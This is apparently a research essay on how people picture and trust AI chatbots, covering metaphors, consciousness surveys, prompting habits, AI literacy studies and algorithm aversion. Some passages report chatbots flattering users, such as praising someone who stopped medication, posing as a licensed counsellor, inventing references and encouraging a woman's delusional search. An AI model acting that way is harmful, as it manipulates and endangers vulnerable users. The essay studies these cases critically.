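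The metaphors became more human-like over the period. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. To measure this, the researchers used a language model to estimate how likely "he", "she" and "it" were to replace "AI" in each answer, as in "___ is a teacher". The score is log[(*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it)]. An answer counts as anthropomorphic if it scores above zero, which means "he" and "she" together are more likely than "it". On this measure anthropomorphism rose by 34%.

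Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%, but these figures deserve less weight. The program scored each answer by its similarity to lists of warm, cold, competent and incompetent words. It rated both "It grinds my gears" and an answer that called AI a computer with no understanding as warm. Such errors may cancel out over a thousand answers a month. But the scale runs from −1 to 1, so an average can be close to zero, and then even a small change is a large percentage of it.

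Women and non-binary people, people of colour, and people in their late thirties or older gave more anthropomorphic metaphors for AI. The older group was more likely to call AI a friend, while younger people more often chose a search engine, a genie or a mirror. Men's metaphors were warmer than women's but less human-like, so comparing AI to a person doesn't necessarily mean liking it. The study doesn't show why these groups differ. Women may, for instance, describe many things, not just AI, in more human terms than men do.

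People who are asked for a metaphor for AI may not mean their answer literally. Someone who compares AI to a professor "because it always has the answer" may mean only that it knows a lot. Users may also pick up metaphors from the companies that make AI. *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design* (2026) notes that OpenAI first presented ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to an earlier program and later as a "superassistant". The paper leaves open whether designers' metaphors generally come before or after users'.

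In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 3% search engines. People gave examples of AI rather than comparisons, so their answers can't show whether the trend towards human-like metaphors continued.

### Looking answers up

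When surveys ask how a chatbot works, most people give a mechanical explanation, though often an incorrect one. In a poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% said that an AI answers a question by looking up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it uses learned patterns to predict which words should come next, according to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), on Punya Mishra's blog.

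These people probably meant what they said, and their answers can be judged right or wrong. The database theory does have some basis. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so a user who sees one list its sources has seen it look something up. Her mistake is to think it then repeats an answer it found, when it composes a new one.

The mistake matters most when the chatbot gets something wrong. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students why language models hallucinate, or produce fluent statements that are false or made up. Of the 52 who answered, most pointed to the way the models generate text. But many described a search engine that invents something when it can't find the answer in its database, and one thought that hallucinations happened "when tokens get very large", although tokens are words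 or pieces of words and don't grow.

A model working without search produces true and false citations in the same way, by choosing likely next tokens. Under the database theory, a true citation would come from a record and a false one from somewhere else. Some of the students checked answers by asking the same model for its source or for how confident it was. The model can make up a source as easily as it made up the answer, so this check is less reliable than it would be with a librarian. Other students asked the same question again and distrusted answers that changed. This is a better test, although a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

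Users also have theories about where their words go. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 21 people who went through the steps of booking a hotel with two chatbots and drew the path they thought their data took. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used an extension from the travel company Expedia. Some participants thought of a chatbot as the representative of its parent company. Participants' drawings were simpler and more consistent for ChatGPT, and they trusted that arrangement more, even though it involved an extra company. Wang and colleagues think the simpler picture made people more trusting. With only 21 participants, this explanation is tentative, but the finding resembles those of the zipper experiments, in which people felt they understood a mechanism until they had to explain it.

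### When the answer is nonsense

People can see the same failure as a fault or as a decision. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave meaningless replies, and then interviewed them. People who had a background in computer science or had used language models a lot thought the program had made an error, while novices thought it was acting on its own.

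The novices' reading fits the gadget experiments by Waytz and colleagues, in which people gave an unpredictable alarm clock slightly higher ratings for having a mind. But the reactions to ChatGPT were stronger. When a program that had seemed soothing and polite produced nonsense, some participants abruptly came to see it as an obscure "alien", and others as a human-like being that might be hostile to people. "Alien" is an odd explanation because it attributes the behavior to an agent but gives the user no way to predict what that agent will do next.

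Rapp and colleagues had few participants, and later chatbots seldom produce the gibberish that ChatGPT 3.5 could. They now more often fail by giving false answers that sound sensible, and users who don't notice an error won't try to explain it.

### Speaking of intentions

Engineers also talk about programs as if they had minds. One of the engineering students complained that ChatGPT accepts a user's wrong solution because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". The student may have meant this literally, or may have used it as shorthand for the model's tendency to agree with people.

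In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to feel that the program understands. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell applies his warning to phrases such as "AI thinks" and recommends plainer language. The review does not call for dropping every word of this kind.

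Anthropomorphic words for AI differ in how much they imply about the system. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) sorts them into groups, with examples such as "the model sees", "the model figures out" and "the model cares about". A researcher who says a model "sees" a photograph usually means the photograph is part of its input. "Cares about" is harder to restate in such plain terms.

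For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people, mostly young, about manipulative chatbot designs. Each person read 11 short scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same request. In one, a user says he has stopped taking his medication and feels he is on a spiritual path, and in the manipulative reply the chatbot says how proud it is of him. Participants then explained what, if anything, seemed manipulative and who was responsible.

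Some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them. Others insisted it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that the system had no inner states but still described its replies in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment. Shi and colleagues did not report how many people were in each group.

The third group may not have been confused. Dennett's chess player also talks about what the program wants because this helps her predict its moves, though she denies that it wants anything. When people talk about a program's purpose, they can also mean the purpose of the people who made it. One participant said the chatbot was "echoing your view so you stay engaged". If the company trained the chatbot on signals that reward engagement, this is a fair description of why it flatters people, and the purpose is the company's.

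The answers about blame are ambiguous in the same way. In a scenario where the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When it listed references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. People who blame the model may not be treating it as a person, since drivers also blame their brakes without thinking that the brakes meant any harm. One participant who held the model responsible said it was in "the LLM's nature to respond to input". To find out what people mean, a researcher would have to ask a further question, such as whether the model could have chosen to act otherwise.

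### Asking about consciousness

Researchers do survey people about whether they literally believe AI is conscious, but the results depend heavily on the question. In a 2024 paper, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported on 300 Americans who had rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly not capable) to 100 (clearly capable). Of these, 67% gave a rating above 1. This could be reported as most people thinking ChatGPT is conscious, but the 67% would include anyone who chose 5 because they were almost sure it isn't.

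A yes-or-no question gives a much lower figure. When the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked Americans whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient, one-fifth said yes, BroBible reports. About one in three chatbot users has at some point thought that their chatbot might be conscious, according to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026).

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and members of the American public, asking them to give probabilities for when AI systems with subjective experience would exist.

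| What people were asked | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How far is ChatGPT capable of conscious experience, from 1 to 100? | Colombatto and Fleming | 67% above 1 |
| Are any existing robots or AIs sentient? | Sentience Institute | About 20% said yes |
| Have you thought that your chatbot might be conscious? | ScienceAlert | About one in three had |
| What is the chance that AI with subjective experience exists by 2024? | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | Median 5% among the public, 1% among researchers |
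| What is the chance that it exists by 2100? | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | Median 60% among the public, 70% among researchers |

The surveys reached different people in different years, so wording can't explain the whole range of answers. But the same person could, without changing her mind, give ChatGPT a 5 out of 100, remember once wondering about it, answer no when asked whether any AI is sentient, and put the chance at 5%. She would count as a believer or a sceptic depending on the question.

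Similarly, people in experiments by Chen and colleagues rated language models much higher for cognitive abilities than for emotions or bodily states. Few people seem to think a chatbot is like a human in every respect, and many have some doubt about whether it has any experience at all.

### Dawkins and Claude

Well-informed people can hold such beliefs too. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in an article that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious. He was not certain, but he found its abilities hard to explain without some kind of inner experience. He wrote that when he suspects Claude is not conscious, he does not say so "for fear of hurting her feelings".

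That remark is at least partly a joke. A polite man might also avoid hurting feelings he only half believes exist, as people do with animals. The rest of the article was a serious argument from a scientist who has spent his career explaining how things that look designed can arise without a designer.

Dawkins is not a computer scientist, but technical knowledge doesn't settle the matter. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had interests and that people should use it only with its consent. He plainly meant it, since he kept saying so in public after Google suspended him. The company then dismissed him. According to The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust*, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also raised the possibility that an AI model may be conscious. He knows far more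 about the system than most people do, and he also has a commercial interest in it.

Most experts deny that today's chatbots are conscious. Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss explain why in a ScienceAlert article. A language model before fine-tuning merely continues a text. Given a question, it might answer, or it might treat the question as dialogue from a crime novel and describe the speaker's murder. Few people would think such a program conscious. Developers then give it the role of a helpful assistant, though they could have chosen a squirrel instead. Koplin and Moss compare the role to a costume.

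One weakness of the costume comparison is that fine-tuning alters the model itself, whereas Koplin and Moss say that the role affects only the shallowest layers of the technology. Lin lists the idea of a removable layer among the common misconceptions about language models. A system's ability to play a squirrel also does not show that it experiences nothing, since an actor can play one too.

Koplin and Moss make a better point when they discuss animals. People think that dogs feel pain largely because dogs behave as if they do, and chatbots can also behave as if they have feelings. But nobody trained dogs on billions of sentences in which people describe pain. A chatbot trained on such text would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any, so its words are poor evidence either way.

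Researchers have therefore looked at how the systems work instead of at their output. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that are important in scientific theories of consciousness, such as a shared workspace through which different parts of a system exchange information. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, but some philosophers and neuroscientists think a living body is necessary.

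Whether AI is conscious is thus in dispute, so survey researchers can't count everyone who says yes as mistaken. BroBible did so when it reported the one-fifth who thought AI was already sentient and added "it isn't" in brackets. Most experts would agree with BroBible, but without an accepted test for consciousness, their agreement is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. The claim that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database is plainly wrong, but nobody can yet settle whether Claude is conscious, even though Claude's saying so is a bad reason to believe it.

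### Please, threats and tips

Prompting habits provide clearer cases, because anyone can test whether they work. In December 2024 the publisher Future asked Americans who used AI whether they were polite to it. About 67% said yes, 55% because it was the right thing to do and 12% to be safe in case of a robot uprising. Neither answer necessarily means that the person believes a chatbot has feelings. People can say "please" to a machine out of habit, or because they don't want to become someone who barks orders, and many of the 12% were probably joking.

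Other users are polite or rude to a model, or offer it a tip, because they think this improves the answers. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said in 2025 that models tend to do better if people threaten them. This could be true even if models don't feel fear. In the text that models learn from, urgent requests may tend to get more careful replies, and a model might reproduce that pattern. In 2023, a team of researchers reported better results from adding phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts.

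Later in 2025, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested Brin's claim on five models. They put hard multiple-choice questions to each model many times, with and without additions such as threats to punch it or kick a puppy, or offers of a $1,000 or trillion-dollar tip. Overall, neither threats nor tips significantly changed the number of correct answers. On single questions, an addition could raise accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points or lower it by as much as 35, but nobody could predict which it would do.

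Tests of politeness have given mixed results. Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University asked GPT-4o 50 questions in five tones of voice. It answered 80.8% correctly when the request was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude. That difference amounts to two questions out of 50, and another set of 50 might well reverse the order. All these tests used models that companies have since replaced, so a habit that was useless in 2025 could in principle work on a newer model.

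A user can easily become convinced that a useless habit works. Suppose 100 people ask a model a question that it answers correctly 60% of the time, whether or not anyone threatens it.

1. Sixty people get the right answer and have no reason to try anything else.
2. Forty get a wrong answer, add a threat and ask again.
3. Of those forty, 24 now get the right answer, because 60% of 40 is 24.

Each of the 24 has seen a threat followed by success, but asking again politely, or in exactly the same words, would have worked just as often. Since people make threats only after a failure, none of them ever sees a threat make a good answer worse. If the 24 post about it online and the other 16 say nothing, newcomers will read 24 reports that threats work and no reports of failure. People can misattribute success to threats in this way without believing that the model has a mind.

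Chatbots' manners may influence people more than the reverse. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates. Of the conversation features they examined, apologies by ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of more use the following week, ahead of any kind of completed task. Ammari and colleagues think students find it rewarding when the program admits a mistake and corrects it.

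The students may have responded to the apology as they would to a person's. But an apology usually follows a complaint, and a student who complains probably intends to keep using the program. The apology may also come with a corrected answer, which is useful however it is phrased. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some students the correction without the apology.

### Delusions

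In a few cases, beliefs about a chatbot become part of a mental illness. Reports describe people who became convinced that a chatbot was a god, a trapped spirit or a lover, or that it had chosen them for a mission. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", though it is not a recognised diagnosis.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations in a given week, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot made ill. Psychotic disorders affect several people in every thousand, so a service with so many users would have many such conversations even if it did no harm. The company's detection methods could also miss people, or flag a novelist writing about a character with delusions.

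One case shows how a chatbot might contribute to psychosis. Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She asked ChatGPT to help her find him. ChatGPT at first said it could not replace him, but later encouraged the search and assured her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Her doctors could not say how much of her illness the chatbot had caused, because she had also gone without sleep for a day and a half and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

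## Whether knowledge and familiarity remove the mystery

Weizenbaum expected ELIZA to lose its magic once someone explained it in plain language. Knowing how a device works could remove the mystery, but so could being used to it. A commuter who rides a streetcar every day stops marvelling at it without learning anything about electric motors. A student can learn from a book how a wing produces lift and still be amazed on her first flight. People who work with AI usually gain knowledge and familiarity together, so researchers have to measure or change them separately to find out which one removes the mystery.

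### Who is keen to use AI

Most people expect knowledge to make AI more attractive. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups, ranging from 30 LinkedIn users to 301 paid survey participants, whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, less, or no differently. Between 64% and 74% of each group answered "more". All 36 senior executives questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

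Across 27 countries, however, support for AI tended to be lower where knowledge of AI was higher. Tully and colleagues measured attitudes with an Ipsos survey from late 2021, which asked, for example, whether AI products made people's lives easier. To measure knowledge, they used an index of each country's AI talent, which combines AI jobs, programming activity and coursework. When one country's talent score was twice another's, about six percentage points fewer of its people, on average, agreed with the statements in favour of AI. The gap shrank to between three and four points after they allowed for differences in income, schooling and life expectancy.

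The country comparison is weak evidence about how knowledge affects a person. The index measures how many specialists a country has, and a country can have many AI engineers while the rest of its people know no more about AI than people elsewhere. The survey also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared.

Tully and colleagues therefore tested individuals in six more studies. Three used 25 multiple-choice questions that they had based on teaching materials and refined with advice from data scientists and programmers. The other three used 17 questions written by Claude and ChatGPT, one for each skill on a published list of what an AI-literate person should be able to do. Tully and colleagues give two sample questions in slides from 2025. One asks which language people use to program a robot, and the answer is Python, not HTML. The other has "neural networks" as its answer and "SWOT analysis",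 a method of business planning, among the wrong choices. Someone could answer both by recognising the terms, without knowing how a model produces a reply.

| Participants | What they rated | Change in rating for each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Using a chatbot for writing assignments, from 1 to 5 | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool, from 1 to 5 | −0.09 |
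| 1,006 people representative of the United States | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks, from 1 to 7 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | Attitude to AI products in general, from 1 to 7 | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks, from 1 to 7 | −0.05 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel, in two groups | Preferring AI to a human, from 1 to 7, for tasks thought to need human traits | −0.12 |
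| | The same, for tasks not thought to need them | +0.08 |

In the representative sample, people who got ten more answers right rated their preference for AI about one point lower on average. Test scores accounted for about 10% of the differences between people in that study but only 0.5% in the study of general attitudes, so most of the variation in how much people favor AI has little to do with their scores.

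### From ignorance to awe

Tully and colleagues explain the link with the example of an AI system that predicts which jokes people will find funny. Someone who knows that the system works by finding patterns in data can see how it might do this without a sense of humour. Someone who doesn't know this may assume that the task requires a sense of humour, and a machine that has one seems magical. The apparent magic inspires awe, which makes that person want to use the machine. Gell's canoe-board owners relied on a similar response from their exchange partners, although those partners had a tradition of carving magic to draw on.

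The researchers measured how magical AI seemed to people by asking how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and measured awe by asking whether thinking about AI gave them goosebumps. Among the 1,000 online participants, each extra correct answer was associated with ratings 0.13 points lower for magic and 0.14 points lower for awe, on scales from 1 to 7.

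In the same study, people who knew less about AI rated it less capable of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car, and they were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. In a follow-up to another study, people who knew less also thought it less ethical to use AI. These findings do not fit the common view that ignorant users are keen on AI because they overrate it. Awe could help explain why they were willing to use AI despite their doubts and fears, since people can be in awe of things that frighten them.

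To estimate how much of the link runs through magic, the researchers used mediation analysis, which divides the total effect *c* into two parts:

*c* = *c*′ + *ab*

Here *a* is the change in the magic rating for each extra correct answer, *b* is the change in willingness for each extra point of magic among people with the same test score, and *c*′ is the rest of the link. In the representative sample, *c* was −0.10 and *a* was −0.09. The researchers estimated that *ab* was between −0.01 and −0.03, so magic accounted for 10% to 30% of the link.

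The calculation assumes that seeing AI as magical comes before willingness, but it cannot test this. People who already like AI may agree that it is magical because they hear the word as a compliment, which would produce the same numbers. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the timing cannot show which came first either.

The last study in the table offers better evidence because the researchers assigned the tasks at random. They had Claude write ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same line of work. In news reporting, for example, one task was writing an opinion piece, which seems to need human traits, and the other was checking facts and sources. Each participant rated only one kind of task. Someone who got 13 of the 17 questions right would rate her preference for AI about 0.7 points lower for tasks that seem to need human traits, and about 0.5 points higher for the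 others, than someone who got 7 right.

General enthusiasm for technology among people who know little about it cannot explain this reversal. The reversal fits the explanation based on magic, since nobody needs to believe that a fact-checking program has a sense of humour. But the researchers randomised the tasks, not people's knowledge. People with higher scores may distinguish more sharply between jobs they think do and do not suit a machine, whether or not they find anything magical.

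### Is knowledge the cause?

People who know more about AI also differ in other ways. Among the 401 online workers, AI test scores correlated strongly (0.51) with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. AI test scores were still linked to AI use after the researchers controlled for this general knowledge, gender, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt new technology, but they could not control for differences they had not measured.

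Careless answering is another possible explanation. Someone who clicks at random gets few questions right, and her ratings average near the middle of each scale. If most attentive people have never used an AI health app, those middling ratings will make her look like an unusually keen user. Carelessness could also produce the reversal if attentive people prefer a human for opinion pieces and a machine for checking facts. The researchers used attention checks, which make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. In the student study, 42% failed the check, though excluding them did not change whether the result was significant.

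Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, went back to the 401 online workers and looked separately at each kind of tool they had used. The overall link remained, but it came mostly from image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. Inouzhe Valdes estimated how likely people with very low and very high test scores (two standard deviations below and above the average) were to have avoided each kind of tool for six months.

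| | Very low score | Very high score |
|---|---|---|
| Had not used a writing assistant such as ChatGPT | 27% | 35% |
| Had not used one of the other kinds of tool | 50% | 82% |

The link for writing assistants was statistically significant with the original study's controls, but not when Inouzhe Valdes allowed for age, income and a few other differences. The link for the other tools was strong either way. Inouzhe Valdes concludes that people who know less try a wider range of AI products, not that they are more receptive to AI in general. Careless answers could also explain the pattern. Between 65% and 78% of participants had never used each of the less common tools, so a few random clicks on those questions would make a large difference. Reanalysing the same answers cannot decide between these explanations, but a new sample would help.

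Studies that ask people to rate their own AI literacy can give the opposite result. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who rated their AI literacy higher were more tolerant of writers who had used AI. The two findings are compatible because a self-rating measures confidence as well as knowledge. Just as people overrated their understanding of zippers, people who use AI a lot may feel that they understand it.

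### Lessons about AI

If people want AI because it seems magical, explaining it should make them want it less. Tully and colleagues warn companies of this and suggest promoting "an aura of magic" to customers who know little about AI, while urging companies not to exploit them. If companies took this advice, they would be creating some of the mystery themselves. But Tully and colleagues did not test the prediction by teaching people about AI, because they thought AI literacy was hard to change in a short time.

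Chen and colleagues showed people a five-minute video that presented language models as machines. The video barely changed beliefs about the models' minds. Viewers felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video, with ratings of 4.98 and 4.48 on scales from 1 to 7. They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. A video this short may teach too little to make the models seem any less magical.

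A longer lesson had more effect on behaviour. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people act as a language model in training. Players predicted the next word, then imitated model answers, then picked the better of two acceptable replies. A display showed their error falling or their reward rising. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated purpose, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel.

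Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did, and the chatbot persuaded fewer of them. The odds ratio was 0.58, so if the chatbot had persuaded half of the control group, it would have persuaded about 37% of the players. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.96. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale in both groups, so a loss of trust does not explain why the chatbot persuaded fewer players.

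Knowing how a model works may not explain the result either. The game included examples of manipulative messages, and players practised choosing persuasive replies about losing weight. They may have learned to recognise a sales pitch, which would also help them resist a human salesman.

Teaching people directly about anthropomorphism seems to reduce it. Markus, Baumann, Pfister and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, gave students online modules about the human-like features of voice assistants and how they can influence users. Afterwards the students rated the assistants as less human-like. But students who have just taken such lessons know which answer their teachers hope for, so some may have changed their ratings more than their beliefs.

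A course can also have the opposite effect. Han surveyed 23 beginners before and after a course in which they used ChatGPT to learn programming and text mining. By the end they saw ChatGPT as more human-like and trusted it more, but also worried more about privacy. With so few learners and no comparison group, the cause is uncertain, but the time they spent using ChatGPT may have mattered more than the lessons.

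### Getting used to a chatbot

Colombatto and Fleming found that people who use ChatGPT more also credit it with more consciousness, but surveys cannot show what repeated use does. Use may change people's beliefs, or people who already believe chatbots are conscious may enjoy them more and keep using them. Suppose that 20 people in 100 think a chatbot has feelings and that using it never changes anyone's mind. If half of those 20 become daily users, but only a quarter of the other 80 do, then a third of daily users will think it has feelings, compared with one in seven of everyone else. Loneliness could also lead people both to use chatbots and to see a mind in them.

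Trends across a population are also hard to interpret. Americans' metaphors for AI became more human-like between 2023 and 2024, but the researchers asked different people each month while the technology was changing. Heyselaar's finding that people were no longer polite to desktop computers also comes from comparing different people, decades apart. To learn what familiarity does, researchers need to follow the same people over time and, ideally, randomly assign what they use.

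In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model by adding or subtracting a set of numbers in its internal state as it wrote replies. The warmest versions joked, talked about themselves and behaved like a friend, and the coldest were formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

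In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points, because people had grown a little tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. People's ratings of how helpful the chatbots were stayed stable.

People also felt less understood as the weeks went by. This measure, which included the sense that the AI was aware of their thoughts and feelings, fell by about 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Yet people reported more sadness when conversations ended, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

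Belief in AI consciousness did not simply fade along with this feeling, but depended partly on how the chatbot behaved. After four weeks, people who had talked to warm chatbots rated AI about 11 points higher for seeming conscious than people who had talked to cold ones, and about 5 points higher for actually being conscious. The second difference did not appear after a single conversation, so it took repeated use to develop. Warm chatbots may have strengthened the belief, cold ones may have weakened it, or both. Either way, familiarity alone does not change everyone's beliefs in the same direction.

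First impressions can also fade and then return. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to chat once a week with a plain, general-purpose chatbot, and compared the participants' ratings of it with their earlier ratings of their own companions.

| How far the new chatbot fell below people's own companions, in points | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
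|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Ability to think, plan and act | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Ability to feel | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Participants at first found the new chatbot almost as human-like as their AI companions. A week later they found it much less human-like, but this impression then partly recovered. They always thought it had much less feeling than their companions. Anyone who had stopped the study in the second week would have concluded that familiarity removes the impression of a mind. However, about a quarter of the participants dropped out, and if the least impressed left first, their departure may explain some of the recovery. People who already have AI companions may also warm to a new chatbot more readily than others would.

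How human-like a chatbot seems may depend more on what a user wants from it than on how long she has used it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Before learning their assignment, participants rated how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to. In the Replika group, those who wanted these things more tended to see the chatbot as more human-like on day 7 (a correlation of 0.34), and the link was about as strong on day 21 (0.38).

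People reported their wish for company before they started using Replika, so using it cannot have caused that wish, though some other trait might explain both the wish and the ratings. General loneliness did not predict who would see Replika as human-like. This qualifies the idea that lonely people see minds in gadgets, since a person can be lonely without wanting to talk to anyone that day. The correlations do not show whether the average user's impression of Replika rose or fell, but after three weeks of daily use, people who wanted company and people who did not still saw it differently.

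## Whether trust follows performance

A user has to decide whether to accept a chatbot's answers, whatever she thinks the chatbot is. She can't inspect how it works, but she may be able to learn how often it is right and rely on it accordingly. She has to learn this separately for each task, because a chatbot can be good at one and poor at another.

### What calibrated trust would look like

Suppose a student has to answer 100 history questions and 100 geometry questions. On her own, she would get 75% of each right. A program gets 90% of the history questions right but only 60% of the geometry questions, and she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.

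| When she follows the program | Expected errors in history | Expected errors in geometry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Half the time in both subjects | 17.5 | 32.5 | 50 |
| Never | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Always in history, never in geometry | 10 | 25 | 35 |

If she follows the program equally often in both subjects, she makes 50 errors no matter how often she follows it, because each extra history answer she accepts prevents 0.15 errors on average and each extra geometry answer adds 0.15. She does better only if she trusts the program more in history than in geometry.

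Calibrated trust here means expecting nine in ten of the history answers and six in ten of the geometry answers to be right. Accepting answers in those proportions would leave her with 45.5 errors, so she should instead accept the program's answers wherever it is more reliable than she is. If she could get only half the geometry questions right alone, she should accept its geometry answers too. Where a mistake would be serious, she should check even the history answers.

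Researchers call it overreliance when people accept wrong advice, and underreliance when they reject advice that is better than their own judgement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that underreliance can do as much harm, although researchers have studied it less.

### Seeing an algorithm err

The best-known older experiments are about underreliance. In the first study of *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and used real applications to forecast how well past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some people then saw how accurate 15 of their own forecasts were, some saw how accurate 15 of the model's were, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine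 their bonus for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model did better than people in all five studies. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and almost twice as large when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster, though in one study the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing a human forecaster's errors did not make people similarly less willing to bet on the human.

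People had some reason to think less of the model after seeing its forecasts. In the first study, these would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so more than four in five forecasts missed by over five percentiles. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. But people were wrong to bet on their own forecasts instead, which would have earned an average of only $1.38.

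Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found something that looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some people read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged people's guesses. The researchers then calculated how much weight each person gave to the advice:

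weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People who were told that advice came from "an algorithm" gave it an average weight of 0.45, equivalent to moving from a first guess of 143 pounds to 152 when the advice was 163. People who were told it came from other people gave it an average weight of 0.30, equivalent to moving from 143 to 149. People also gave more weight to an algorithm when they forecast how popular songs would be and whom a stranger would find attractive. Even so, they probably gave the algorithm's weight estimate too little. A weight of about 0.5 is generally best for advice from one randomly chosen person, and the 163-pound estimate was the average of 415 people's guesses and only a pound too low.

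Differences in design can explain most of the apparent conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 experiments who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than the human. The two teams also made different comparisons. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between it and their own estimate.

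Attachment to one's own judgement does not fully explain why people reject a model after seeing its errors. In one study by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing the errors made people less willing to choose the model even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. But errors do not always have this effect. In a 1999 study, people still preferred a computer's advice on logic problems after they had seen it make mistakes.

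Logg and colleagues found that professionals who make forecasts about national security gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Trust also depends on the task. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps, but that people prefer not to leave medical decisions to an algorithm and hesitate to use one for anything that seems subjective. *In Praise of Computation* offered people a choice between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings, and they split about equally. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not.

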